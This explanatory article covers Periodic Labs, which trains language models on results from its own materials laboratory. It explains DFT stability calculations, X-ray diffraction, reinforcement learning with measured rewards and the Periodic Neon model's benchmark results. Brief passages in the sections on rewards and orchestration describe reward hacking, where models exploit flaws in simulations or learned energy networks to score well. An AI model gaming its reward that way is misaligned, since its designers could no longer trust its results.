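# Periodic Labs: training AI scientists on experiments from autonomous laboratories

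## Periodic Labs and its case against training on text alone

Periodic Labs is a Californian company that trains language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to do research in physics, chemistry and materials science. It runs its own laboratory so the models can learn from experiments as well as text. Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded it in 2025. They want to build what they call an AI scientist, a system that reads the literature, runs simulations, proposes experiments and revises its ideas in light of the results. Their most distant goal is a material that superconducts (carries current without resistance) at a much higher temperature than any known material.

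Both founders have a background in physics. Fedus worked on a dark-matter experiment at MIT before moving into machine learning. At Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, he helped scale language models to a trillion parameters. According to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on a podcast interview with him, he joined OpenAI in 2022, became one of the creators of ChatGPT, took charge of the post-training team in October 2024 and left in March 2025. Cubuk led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind and worked on GNoME, a 2023 project that used machine learning to predict many new stable crystals. GNoME relied on active learning, in which software picks the next calculation to run, but did not use a language model. Fedus recalls that when the two men discussed this, they agreed that language models and active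 learning should be combined.

Cubuk had been more doubtful a year before the launch. He explains in Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* that he worried because machine learning works best on cases like those in its training set, while scientists care almost entirely about cases outside it. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, changed his mind. It showed that a model could get better results by using more computation when answering, which offered a way to improve models other than adding training data. He did not think such models were good enough for discovery yet, and said they most needed a laboratory.

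Periodic Labs launched publicly at the end of September 2025 with $300 million and a staff of roughly 30, about half of them machine-learning researchers and the rest physicists and chemists. Its laboratory is in Menlo Park. The company planned to spend a large part of the money on computing for training and simulations, which surprised even Cubuk, who ten years earlier would have expected the instruments to cost more. According to Forge's *Periodic Labs IPO*, which estimates valuations from incorporation filings, the company raised another $750 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $7.5 billion, with AMP PBC as the key investor. In September 2026 it released its first model, Periodic Neon, which interprets X-ray diffraction patterns.

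### Training stages and rewards

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes how it behaves.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an interview with both founders from the time of Periodic Labs' launch, Fedus described how OpenAI did this for the first ChatGPT. The team first trained the model on example requests paired with good answers. People then compared two answers to the same request and said which they preferred. A second model, the reward model, learned from many such choices to score answers the way people would. Those scores were the reward signal for reinforcement learning, which made the language model more likely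 to produce the kinds of answer that score well.

Rewards based on people's preferences between two answers capture style, intent and form but are not very sensitive to correctness, Fedus said in his 2026 interview. The first reward models, he says, amounted to an instruction to "be a friendly assistant" and could not detect whether mathematics was correct or a program would run. ChatGPT could still succeed because a chatbot can be useful without being right about everything.

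Coding models advanced by another route, which relied on unit tests, small pieces of code that check whether other code works. A model proposes a change to a program, and if the tests go from failing to passing, training reinforces whatever the model did to get there. Such a check is a verifiable reward, and Fedus credits the rise of coding agents to combining verifiable rewards with long reasoning at the time of answering. Brendan Foody, who interviewed him, added that the code-sharing site GitHub already held a vast number of human-written programs with tests included, and that most sciences have nothing like it.

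Mathematics has a similar advantage. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, some with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No formal system can check whether a new alloy will crack when hot, as 机器之心 remarks, so someone has to make the alloy and heat it.

### The argument

Periodic's founding statement and the founders' interviews contain an argument with five premises.

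1. The usable text of the internet is finite, and the leading models have exhausted it. Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* gives the supply as about 10 trillion tokens.

2. Published measurements are noisy. One of the company's engineers looked up the values that the literature reports for a single material property and found that they spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those numbers can at best reproduce the spread, Fedus argues, and is no closer to the true value. Cubuk has the same complaint about formation enthalpy, roughly the energy it takes to assemble atoms into a given structure, and about the existing datasets on superconductors.

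3. Papers omit procedural detail. Behind a sentence such as "we synthesised this material" lie, by Fedus's reckoning, a million or more degrees of freedom in how the work was actually done.

4. Negative results are missing. Researchers seldom publish an experiment that did not give the hoped-for outcome, so nearly everything a model reads about making materials worked. Cubuk adds that a failure depends on its context, since a recipe that fails for one group may succeed for another that does something differently.

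5. Only an experiment decides between hypotheses that fit what is already known. Fedus imagines a superintelligent system that has surveyed all human knowledge, discarded the claims that do not hang together and run its simulations. It would end up with several hypotheses about the world and no way to find out which is true. "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient," he wrote at the launch, in a line that Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* quotes.

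Periodic's argument depends least on the premise that text has been exhausted, though that premise got the most attention at the launch. The figure is imprecise, and in the No Priors interview *AI for Atoms* (April 2026), Fedus put the training data of the open models that Periodic builds on at tens of trillions of tokens. More importantly, an internet ten times the size would still lack the failed syntheses and furnace settings that nobody wrote down. Cubuk makes the same point in what he calls the simpler answer, which is that the experimental data the company wants does not exist.

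If the literature is too noisy, too sparse in detail and too short of failures for a model to learn materials science from it, somebody must run new experiments and record them properly. Periodic plans to put those records into the model by mid-training, which is continued pretraining on new, specialised data such as descriptions of crystal structures, simulation results and accounts of how someone made a compound. Each record has to include the hypothesis, the procedure and the outcome. Fedus points out that a twenty-year-old simulation file is nearly worthless by itself, because nobody can tell what its maker was trying to do or whether it counted as a success. This context is hard to capture even in the company's own laboratory. The team at one point had its scientists wear head cameras, which they disliked, and then settled for voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

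This part of the argument concerns only the use of experiments as training data. The model need not choose the experiments, and Periodic need not own the laboratory, since a contract laboratory or a well-kept public archive could supply the same records. Fedus's favourite comparison is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which succeeded because it could learn from an archive of structures that biologists had spent decades measuring.

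The second, more ambitious claim is that experiments should also supply the reward. Fedus describes the objective as replacing the graders that check mathematics and code with a physical one. The model would use simulations as tools, as a coding agent uses a browser or a Python interpreter, but training would aim to improve the measured result. Where a simulation and a measurement disagreed, training would use the measurement. "Nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment," he says. Cubuk also sees this as a way to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Models in reinforcement learning often do this, and they can exploit flaws in a simulation to do it, but a measured critical temperature, the temperature below which a material superconducts, is much harder to fake.

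Hardly anyone would deny the fifth premise, that experiments settle which hypothesis is true, but it does not by itself support using experiments as a reward. A chemist could run the deciding experiment, note the answer and leave the model unchanged. The conclusion also requires that feedback from one round of experiments makes a model better at proposing the next, within the number of experiments that a laboratory can feasibly run. The founders believe this. Cubuk says that a model should be taught the method of inquiry, in which the first results are probably wrong and one tries again. Fedus told No Priors that the power lies in an interactive closed loop and not in a pool of data. Both made these statements before the company had released a model. In 2025 the company had also not settled on a reward. Asked what the system would optimise, Cubuk listed a higher critical temperature, tolerance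 of stronger magnetic fields and better mechanical properties, and called the choice an empirical question.

Anjney Midha, the investor who conducted the launch interview, asked the founders why general models would not eventually master physics too, since scaling laws show that language models improve predictably with more data and computation. Fedus replied that the laws hold only for test questions that resemble the training data. Training a model on more code makes it a better programmer but does not enable it to cure cancer, because the code does not contain the knowledge it would need.

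Cubuk answered that performance on unfamiliar tasks also improves as a power law, but the exponent may be so small that the improvement is useless in practice. He gave no values. For illustration, if the error falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the amount of training data, then halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is four times as much if α is 0.5, and about a million times as much if α is 0.05. He proposes moving the training data closer to the target, which in this case means making measurements. He also offers a guess that some undiscovered law, comparable to those of thermodynamics, limits how well anyone can predict beyond their data. The exponents for real scientific tasks have to be measured too, and they may differ a good deal between tasks.

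Periodic still relies on training on text. It starts from models that others have pretrained, and Fedus says it spends "zero effort" on improving their ability to code. For coding, it uses products such as Codex and Claude Code. He also reports that a model with this background needs comparatively few examples when it moves into a new area of chemistry. So the company argues that text alone is not enough, and its case depends on general models already being good at reading, reasoning and using tools.

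### Why materials came first

Fedus gives several practical reasons for starting an AI scientist on materials rather than another science. Experiments are fairly quick, so the model gets feedback soon. The signal-to-noise ratio is tolerable. Physicists have already written simulators for large classes of materials, so the system can narrow the candidates before running experiments in the lab.

Powder synthesis also suits machines. It involves mixing powders of existing materials and heating them until they react to form a new material. Cubuk compares the skill required to that of the coffee-making robot at San Francisco's airport, but says the method can yield new superconductors and magnets.

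Superconductors also have a technical advantage as a target. Many useful properties of a material depend on its defects and the fine arrangement of its grains, which simulations handle badly. According to Cubuk, the critical temperature usually depends more on the crystal itself, so a good prediction about the crystal is more likely to hold for a real sample. Work on superconductors also involves smaller goals that would be worth achieving anyway, such as automated synthesis. Cubuk compares this to OpenAI and DeepMind, which announced that they would build general intelligence and produced many useful things along the way.

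Periodic also wants to sell AI assistants for engineers to companies in semiconductors, aerospace and defence, which spend heavily on materials research and have few AI tools made for it. The founders argue that these engineers work much as Periodic does, by reading documents, running simulations, trying something and learning from the result. One prospective customer in 2025 mainly wanted to automate simulations that it spent a long time training people to run. That is a much more modest goal than discovering a new superconductor, and it would not obviously require Periodic to have a laboratory.

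It is less clear how far starting with materials leads towards a general AI scientist. Fedus told No Priors that the company sees some transfer between systems strongly governed by quantum mechanics, but that learning to represent these accurately does little to help a model with fluid dynamics. If so, each distant field may need its own experiments, and the company plans to build a process it can repeat in each field.

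Two objections apply even in the first field. The first is that general models may not need the process. At the launch, The American Bazaar (2025) contrasted Periodic with leaders in the field who expect significant scientific breakthroughs from large language models themselves. If they are right, a laboratory is useful for checking a model's answers but not essential for training it. The second objection is that automated laboratories may not produce reliable results. A measurement is hard to fake, but software still has to work out what the sample is and what the instrument has recorded, and Cubuk conceded to Latitude Media that this step was still "pretty difficult right now for AI tools". If a laboratory misidentified its own products, the error would enter both the training data and the reward.

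## How the laboratory, the simulations and the model fit together

Periodic's system has three parts: a language model, a set of physics simulations and a laboratory that can run many experiments. In one pass through the planned loop, the model reads the relevant papers and proposes a compound and variants of it. Simulations screen out the candidates that are unlikely to exist. The model writes a recipe for one of the remaining candidates, robots and technicians mix and heat the powders, and instruments measure what comes out of the furnace. The hypothesis, the procedure and the outcome go into one record, which the model uses to choose what to try next.

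People may do some of this work. Cubuk told Latitude Media that AI was not yet better than humans at coming up with hypotheses, so scientists might supply some of them and leave the execution to the AI. He also does not prioritize full automation, because automating every task in the laboratory would eventually require humanoid robots. In April 2026 Fedus told No Priors that the company was using simple off-the-shelf robots alongside human staff, and that automating physical equipment is slow because it requires very careful design.

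### Predicting which compounds are stable

Choosing three elements from about 80 usable ones gives 82,160 combinations, each with many possible proportions and crystal structures. Nobody can make them all, so the loop needs a quick way to discard candidates. The standard tool is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from the behaviour of its electrons.

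Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to treat them all together, and the equation for N electrons has 3N coordinates. DFT works instead with the electron density n, which depends on only three. It writes the electrons' energy as

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + H[n] + XC[n]

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is their attraction to the atomic nuclei, H is their average repulsion, and XC corrects for everything the other terms miss. A program starts with a guessed density, calculates the electrical environment that density creates, and solves for the electrons in that environment to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing. It then moves each atom slightly in the direction of the force on it and repeats the whole process until the atoms stop moving.

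Nobody knows the exact form of XC, so physicists choose among approximations called functionals. Two functionals will usually give different energies for the same crystal.

The energy of one compound means little by itself. What matters is whether the same atoms could reach a lower energy in some other form, including a mixture of other compounds. Take an invented compound A₃B with a formation energy of −0.25 electronvolts (eV) per atom, which means that its energy is 0.25 eV per atom below that of the separate elements A and B. It looks stable. Suppose, though, that the compound AB has a formation energy of −0.60 eV per atom. The four atoms of A₃B could become two atoms of pure A and two atoms of AB, and the average energy of that mixture is

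½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.60) = −0.30 eV per atom

So A₃B lies 0.05 eV per atom above the mixture and would release energy by decomposing. With a formation energy of −0.35 eV per atom, it would be stable. Repeating this comparison at every composition gives a boundary of lowest available energies, called the convex hull. Materials scientists rank candidates by how far their energy lies above it.

Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, reports that GNoME, Cubuk's project at DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and identified 380,000 of them as stable. Whether a compound is classed as stable depends on which competing compounds are considered, because one that nobody has thought of may have a lower energy. A compound above the hull can also persist, as diamond does indefinitely at ordinary pressure despite having a slightly higher energy than graphite. Cubuk expects that some promising superconductors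 will lie above the hull, and that chemists will have to force the atoms into the desired phase by controlling how fast the reactions run.

### Faster substitutes and what they leave out

The computing time for standard DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies the time by about eight. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, quantum-mechanical calculations on a single material could take days on a supercomputer cluster. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model, now usually a neural network, trained on many DFT results to predict the energy directly. IAIFI says this could be thousands of times faster.

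Most of these networks treat a material as a graph. Each atom is a node, with an edge to every neighbour within a fixed distance. Each layer passes information along the edges, so after several layers an atom's description also reflects atoms beyond that distance. The network turns these descriptions into a total energy E. The force on an atom at position x is F = −∂E/∂x, which points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, so a laboratory can screen a very long list of candidates with a potential and save DFT for the best ones.

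*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading models and shows how quickly they have grown. A model from 2022 had 0.23 million parameters and was trained on 0.19 million atomic configurations, while the paper's own largest model has 11.5 billion parameters and was trained on 473 million configurations. The training data came from DFT calculations with several different functionals, so the network also receives a label for each example's dataset. Without some such correction, a difference between functionals could easily be much larger than the 0.05 eV that decided the outcome for A₃B.

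Both methods leave out things that matter in a furnace. The DFT energy is for a perfectly repeating crystal at absolute zero. At a temperature T, the stable phase is the one with the lowest free energy, G = H − TS, where H is the enthalpy (close to the DFT energy at ordinary pressure) and S is the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements and vibrations are available to the atoms. At 900 °C, a phase with a higher energy can be the stable one because it has more entropy. The hull also doesn't include reaction speed, so a stable compound may form too slowly for anyone to make it. In real samples, two elements may occupy the same sites at random where the simulation assumed a regular pattern, and every sample has missing atoms and boundaries between grains.

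Physicists can add some of this back. A potential is fast enough to simulate hot, moving atoms, or a larger block of crystal with a few atoms missing. But such a simulation typically covers nanoseconds, and ten hours in a furnace is 36 trillion nanoseconds. Potentials are also least reliable for arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data, and a search for new materials will keep producing such arrangements.

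### How the language model directs the tools

Fedus calls the language model an "orchestration layer". It directs the experiments and uses smaller neural networks that Periodic builds specially for atoms. These networks respond faster than a language model and have some symmetry built in, so that rotating a crystal, for example, should not change its predicted energy. Cubuk told Anjney Midha, in the launch interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, that the work is divided this way because language is good for expressing a synthesis recipe, while geometric networks are better at representing atoms.

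The language model might write a short program that passes a thousand structures to an interatomic potential, send the best twenty to a DFT code, and work out why three of the calculations failed. It should be able to handle the programming, because Fedus describes physics code as mostly rather hacky scripts. Scientific judgement is harder. One of Periodic's physicists read through the reasoning of a company model and called it "all wrong", because the model should have been thinking at a higher level, in terms of symmetries. Fedus concluded that training has to reward the strategies that good physicists use.

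Fedus told No Priors that the specialised networks can also serve as reward functions. They would give the language model a score much sooner than a furnace experiment could, but the score is easier to exploit than a measurement. A search for low predicted energies tends to find structures whose energies the network has underestimated, which is a reason to make the material even when the simulation looks convincing.

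### From recipe to powder

Robots can easily mix and heat powders, which is part of why Periodic began with powder synthesis, but the recipe has to specify a good deal. Yttrium barium copper oxide, which physicists have known as a superconductor since 1987, is a good example. A chemist mixes yttrium oxide, barium carbonate and copper oxide in the ratio 1:4:6 and heats them to roughly 900 °C, where they react:

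Y₂O₃ + 4 BaCO₃ + 6 CuO → 2 YBa₂Cu₃O₆.₅ + 4 CO₂

Atoms move slowly through solids, so the grains must be small and in close contact, and chemists making yttrium barium copper oxide often grind the product and heat it again. They then cool it slowly in oxygen so that it absorbs more of the gas. The compound superconducts below about 92 kelvin if it has close to seven oxygen atoms per formula unit, but not at all if it has six. Two laboratories could therefore start with identical powders and report opposite results because their furnaces contained different gases.

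A stability calculation does not supply these instructions, so the model would have to get them from published recipes, which are imperfect, and from its own trials. Other laboratories are working on the same problem. Researchers at Ames National Laboratory have found that a crystal-growing technique they developed can also map the conditions under which materials form, according to AZoM's *Novel Crystal Growth Protocol Challenges Super Intelligence Material Models* (2026).

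### Identifying the product

After heating, the chemists know which elements they put in but not which phases they have made. X-ray diffraction (XRD) helps by revealing the distances between planes of atoms. When X-rays enter a crystal at an angle θ to a set of planes, each plane reflects a small part of the beam. A ray that reflects from one plane travels 2d sin θ further than a ray that reflects from the plane above it, where d is the distance between the two. The reflections reinforce each other when this extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ, which is Bragg's law:

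nλ = 2d sin θ

A common copper X-ray source emits at a wavelength of 1.5406 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre). For planes 2.0 angstroms apart and n = 1, sin θ = 1.5406 / 4.0 = 0.385, so θ is about 22.65 degrees. Instruments measure the angle between the incoming and outgoing beams, which is 2θ, so the first peak is at about 45.3 degrees.

Every crystal has many sets of planes. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where in that unit. In a powder the grains point in all directions, so some grains lie at the right angle for each set of planes, and one scan collects the whole pattern. But the scan loses the three-dimensional information that a single large crystal would give. MIT News reports that for thousands of powdered materials, scientists have diffraction patterns but no solved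 structure.

Calculating the pattern of a known structure is much easier. In *Rust-accelerated powder X-ray diffraction simulation for high-throughput and machine-learning-driven materials science*, Lebeda, Drahokoupil and colleagues (2026) tested a faster program for this on more than 515,000 structures. For one large organic crystal, it cut the time from almost 24 hours to one minute. Speed matters because models that interpret diffraction are often trained on millions of calculated patterns. Researchers make these patterns more realistic by adding noise, broadening the peaks and simulating grains that line up instead of pointing in random directions.

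A laboratory has to work backwards from the pattern to the phases that produced it. Its product is often a mixture, and a mixture's pattern is roughly the sum of the patterns of its phases. Suppose the planes 2.0 angstroms apart belong to the compound the chemists wanted, and an unwanted phase has planes 2.01 angstroms apart. By Bragg's law, the unwanted phase's peak lies at 45.07 degrees, only 0.24 degrees from the compound's. Grains about 30 nanometres across broaden each peak to roughly 0.3 degrees, so the two merge into one. A single phase whose composition varies from grain to grain could produce a very similar peak.

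The rest of the pattern may resolve the ambiguity, unless there is so little of the unwanted phase that its other peaks disappear in the noise. There are also many combinations to consider, since 30 known phases give 4,060 possible sets of three, and the sample may contain a phase that nobody has described.

Other instruments measure the property the chemists want. If a sample's electrical resistance falls to zero, something in it probably superconducts, but in a mixture the superconductor could be a minor phase. If the laboratory attributes the superconductivity to the wrong compound, it will go on to make variants of that compound and find nothing.

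### Keeping the record

When the expected compound doesn't appear, it may be unstable, the recipe may be wrong, or someone may have misread the diffraction pattern. Recording only "failed" doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Fedus wants to check each result against simulations and the literature and look for anomalies. That requires a record of the hypothesis and the full procedure as well as the measurement. Keeping the raw diffraction pattern also makes sense, because a better model could reinterpret it later.

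The voice notes and notebook uploads that replaced head cameras are meant to capture the hypothesis and the procedure. In the October 2026 interview that 机器之心 reported, Fedus said he had not expected the data to become too much so soon. The laboratory was still small when its scientists and engineers said they could not make sense of it all and needed help. In April, he had similarly said that better automation soon creates a bottleneck in intelligence. A model that interprets measurements is therefore useful even if it never proposes a new compound.

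### How a result changes the model

A new result can guide the next experiment without further training of the model. The language model receives the result along with the relevant papers, compares it with its prediction and adjusts the recipe or the simulation. Cubuk described this basic loop to Latitude Media. Because the model's parameters don't change, it can use the result later only if it is given the record again.

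Mid-training on laboratory records and simulation results puts that knowledge into the model's parameters. Fedus cautions that mixing several datasets does not guarantee that the model will connect them. The test is whether adding one dataset improves the model's performance on the others. Measurements will be scarce at first, so to get more from each one, Cubuk suggests running many simulations related to an experiment. A result of only three numbers may then confirm or refute a large share of them. At the launch he described mid-training as something the company was already doing, but gave no results.

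Post-training can use experts' worked analyses to teach the model how to go from a raw measurement to a conclusion. The company has reported post-training Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters, on data from its own laboratory.

The most ambitious route is reinforcement learning with the measured outcome as the reward. Suppose the model writes four recipes for the same compound, and the laboratory finds that it makes up 10, 0, 60 and 30 per cent of the products. A common method of reinforcement learning scores each attempt by how far it is above or below the average, which is 25 per cent here, so the scores are −15, −25, +35 and +5. Training then makes the reasoning and choices behind the third recipe more likely and those behind the second less likely. If the software has misread the third sample, training will reinforce the wrong reasoning and choices.

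The founders have presented this as their objective since the launch. Neon's job is narrower, since it interprets diffraction patterns but does not choose the experiments. A coding model can collect thousands of rewards in the time a furnace takes to produce these four.

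## Does a model need its own laboratory to learn science?

A developer of general-purpose models could agree with everything Periodic says about missing data and still see no need for its own laboratory. A model can request an experiment much as it requests a web search, read the result, and decide what to request next, all without being retrained. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes roughly this role for AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where it does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling people or robots how to run them.

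General models have also become better at science without a laboratory. In the interview that 机器之心 reported, Fedus recalls testing new models on his own quantum mechanics question. They all answered badly until the first reasoning models, which began to get it right and to correct themselves along the way. More than a year ago, at Periodic's launch, *Investing in Periodic Labs* (Midha, 2025) called AI models "still terrible at physics, chemistry, and the many applied fields" related to them.

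General models have outperformed specialised ones before. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on general text and 363 billion tokens of financial documents. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several of the same tests without special training in finance. Periodic has an advantage over Bloomberg because it starts from someone else's strong general model and can switch to a better one. It also hopes that its measurements, unlike financial documents, contain knowledge that a general model cannot get elsewhere.

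### A general model in a rented laboratory

The clearest demonstration of the alternative comes from biology. In February 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, an account of its work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs automated laboratories for customers. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a liquid extracted from broken-up cells. The mixture has many ingredients, and changing the amount of one can alter the best amount of another.

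GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and software rejected any that the equipment could not prepare. Ginkgo's robots prepared the rest and measured how much protein each made. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round, while people mostly prepared reagents and loaded the machines. Over six rounds the robots ran more than 36,000 different reactions on 580 plates. The cost of ingredients fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698. OpenAI did not train GPT-5 on the results.

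So a general model can make useful progress in a laboratory that its developer does not own. But the task was favourable, because the test protein is fluorescent, so a sample's brightness gives the yield directly, and one plate holds hundreds of reactions. By contrast, all the samples in a furnace get the same heating schedule, and someone then has to work out what they contain. GPT-5 was also improving a known process, so a conventional optimisation program might have found part of the saving with the same 36,000 reactions.

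The Ginkgo work also doesn't show how much more a model would gain from training on such results. Periodic is betting that the gain is large, and so is Radical AI, another start-up. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Radical AI also considers the published experimental data too poor to train models for physics and chemistry, and has raised money for an automated laboratory.

### How much text is left, and how good is it?

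Periodic's figure of 10 trillion tokens for the supply of text is far too low. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate is adjusted for quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. The paper projects that developers will use the whole stock some time between 2026 and 2032. By 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Text is running out more slowly than Periodic's founders suggested, although most of what remains has nothing to do with making materials.

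The complaint about noise has better support. *The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD)* (Kirklin, Saal et al., 2015) compared formation energies from DFT with 1,670 measured values and found an average difference of 0.096 eV per atom. When more than one source had measured the same compound, their values differed by an average of 0.082 eV per atom. This disagreement between measurements is larger than the 0.05 eV that made the invented compound A₃B unstable.

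These numbers also support the other side, because they suggest that a good part of the apparent error in simulations is really error in the measurements, and a developer can produce as many simulations as it can pay for. Noise alone also does not stop a model from learning. If errors are independent, averaging n measurements divides the typical error by √n, so the average of a hundred measurements, each off by about 0.08 eV, would be off by about 0.008 eV.

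Errors that many papers share do more damage, as do unrecorded differences between samples, such as in the oxygen content of yttrium barium copper oxide. When published values of one property span many orders of magnitude, the samples probably differed in some such way. A single laboratory with fixed instruments and full records can remove much of this variation, but it can also repeat one calibration mistake in every record, with no second laboratory to catch it.

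### What models gain from failures

In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016) trained a model on nearly 4,000 reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including ones that had failed. When choosing conditions for growing crystals from ingredients the group had not tried before, the model succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the chemists. This was a small model for one family of compounds, but it was trained entirely on existing records.

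In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) took a language model that predicts the products of chemical reactions and used reinforcement learning to train it on failures as well as successes. The failures helped most when successes were scarce. In one dataset, the model needed as few as 20 successful reactions if it also had at least 40 times as many failures. A search for new superconductors would also produce far more failures than successes.

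A third study makes the best case for controlling a laboratory. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) found that chemists kept choosing the same ingredients, with 17 per cent of the amines (a class of organic molecule) appearing in 79 per cent of the reported compounds. The team then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen conditions. An ingredient's popularity had no bearing on whether the reaction worked, and models trained on the small random dataset beat models trained on larger sets that people had chosen. Better record-keeping would not have fixed this, because the missing experiments had never been run. Someone had to choose and pay for them, though a contract laboratory could have done the work.

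### Periodic Neon

Periodic's own evidence is its diffraction model, Neon. The fullest account is 网易's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. Periodic started from Kimi K2.6, a later version of Moonshot's model that anyone can download, and trained it further on papers, code and laboratory data. It then applied reinforcement learning with its own experimental data. It also built what it calls a scientific harness, software that gives the model the context of each experiment, materials databases and tools for analysing diffraction patterns.

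To test how well Neon identifies phases, Periodic assembled FrontierXRD, a set of 134 real samples. The complex samples with an accepted answer contained about five phases on average, and the company says such a sample can take an expert several hours. Neon succeeded on 55.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for Kimi K2.6 before Periodic's training.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, then leading general models, also scored below Neon with the same harness. According to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Fable 5.1 scored about 40 per cent, and Neon cost a little over $4 per problem at its highest setting, compared with a little over $7 for the two general models. With 134 samples, chance could move a score of 55 per cent by about eight points either way, so Neon's lead over Fable 5.1 is probably real, and its improvement over Kimi K2.6 is far too large to be luck.

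Specialised training therefore made a very large difference to the model Periodic started from, but the gap between the trained model and the best general models was much smaller. Fable 5.1 had no access to Periodic's training data, yet it solved about two-fifths of the problems with the company's tools. The tools themselves matter a great deal. 网易 reports that, at a similar cost per problem, the harness achieved 3.8 times the success rate of Claude Code with standard diffraction software. A company could build or buy such tools without owning a laboratory.

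The comparison with Kimi K2.6 also combines the effects of papers, code, laboratory data and reinforcement learning. To isolate the laboratory's contribution, Periodic could train the same base model on simulated diffraction patterns of mixtures, which are easy to produce, and compare it with the model trained on real samples. A score of 50 per cent for the simulation-trained model would mean the real samples had added little, while a score of 15 per cent would make a strong case for laboratory data.

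To test whether Neon had learned more than the chemistry in its training set, Periodic prepared another 198 problems from chemical systems it had excluded from training. Neon again beat the general models, though the company acknowledges that these problems are easier than FrontierXRD. All the results come from Periodic's own tests.

Fedus pointed out that the company had used little hardware, about 1,300 Nvidia H200 processors at the peak of the final training. OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors for Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But Periodic's figure leaves out the pretraining that Moonshot had already paid for. Astra also has to do much more than read diffraction patterns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists tasks involving online forms, customer records and websites, as well as the analysis of scientific data.

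In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's model as a cheaper option for complex coding and analysis. Periodic may since have lost the lead it held over general models in September, although it could also apply its data to a newer base model.

Neon has not discovered a material, and its success does not depend on experiments serving as a live reward. Interpreting a stored pattern is more like solving a coding problem with known tests, because the model can attempt the same pattern a thousand times without anyone heating another sample. Maini says synthesis and measurement could show unambiguously whether a model is right, "with no human labeler". But for a mixture of five phases, someone first has to establish the right answer, and experts can disagree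 about it. Periodic says it is now extending the model's work to planning syntheses and choosing the next experiment, which would test the more ambitious claim that experiments can serve as a live reward.

### How quickly can a laboratory supply rewards?

A hypothetical laboratory with 100 furnaces, each running two single-sample batches a day, would produce 200 results a day, or 73,000 a year. If a software company had 10,000 machines that each took a minute to test a program, they would produce 14.4 million results a day and pass the laboratory's annual total in under eight minutes.

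Delay is another difficulty, because a furnace result arrives half a day after the model wrote the recipe. If training has continued in the meantime, the result is feedback on the choices of an older version of the model.

Periodic has a reasonable reply, which is that each experiment can teach much more than one mark. The average information in a pass-or-fail result, measured in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

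where p is the chance of success. A fair coin toss gives one bit. If only one sample in 100 succeeds, a verdict gives about 0.08 bits, because nearly everyone would have guessed the answer. If simulations discard enough bad candidates to raise the success rate to one in ten, a verdict gives about 0.47 bits, nearly six times as much. And if the laboratory identifies three phases from a list of 30, it has picked one of 4,060 possible sets, which can give up to 12 bits.

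But ordinary reinforcement learning reduces all this to a single score, such as the share of the product that is the intended compound. The rest of the information has to reach the model through mid-training or as notes for the next recipe. 网易 reports that Periodic keeps its processors busy while the furnaces run by having the model analyse earlier experiments. The company has also found that reinforcement learning works better after mid-training on scientific material.

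The coding example also exaggerates the gap for harder scientific work. According to 网易, one complete attempt at a scientific problem can take the model more than an hour because it repeatedly calls databases and specialist software. Thousands of attempts can still run in parallel, while every extra furnace needs floor space and maintenance. A live experimental reward seems feasible for a model that already knows a lot of chemistry and needs relatively few corrections, but it would be very slow as the main way to teach chemistry. The Ginkgo robots ran 36,000 reactions to improve one process, and the imaginary furnaces would need 180 days to run that many.

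### Does the skill carry over to other materials?

The cost of Periodic's approach depends on how much a model trained in one field has to relearn in the next. The founders treat the amount of relearning as an open question.
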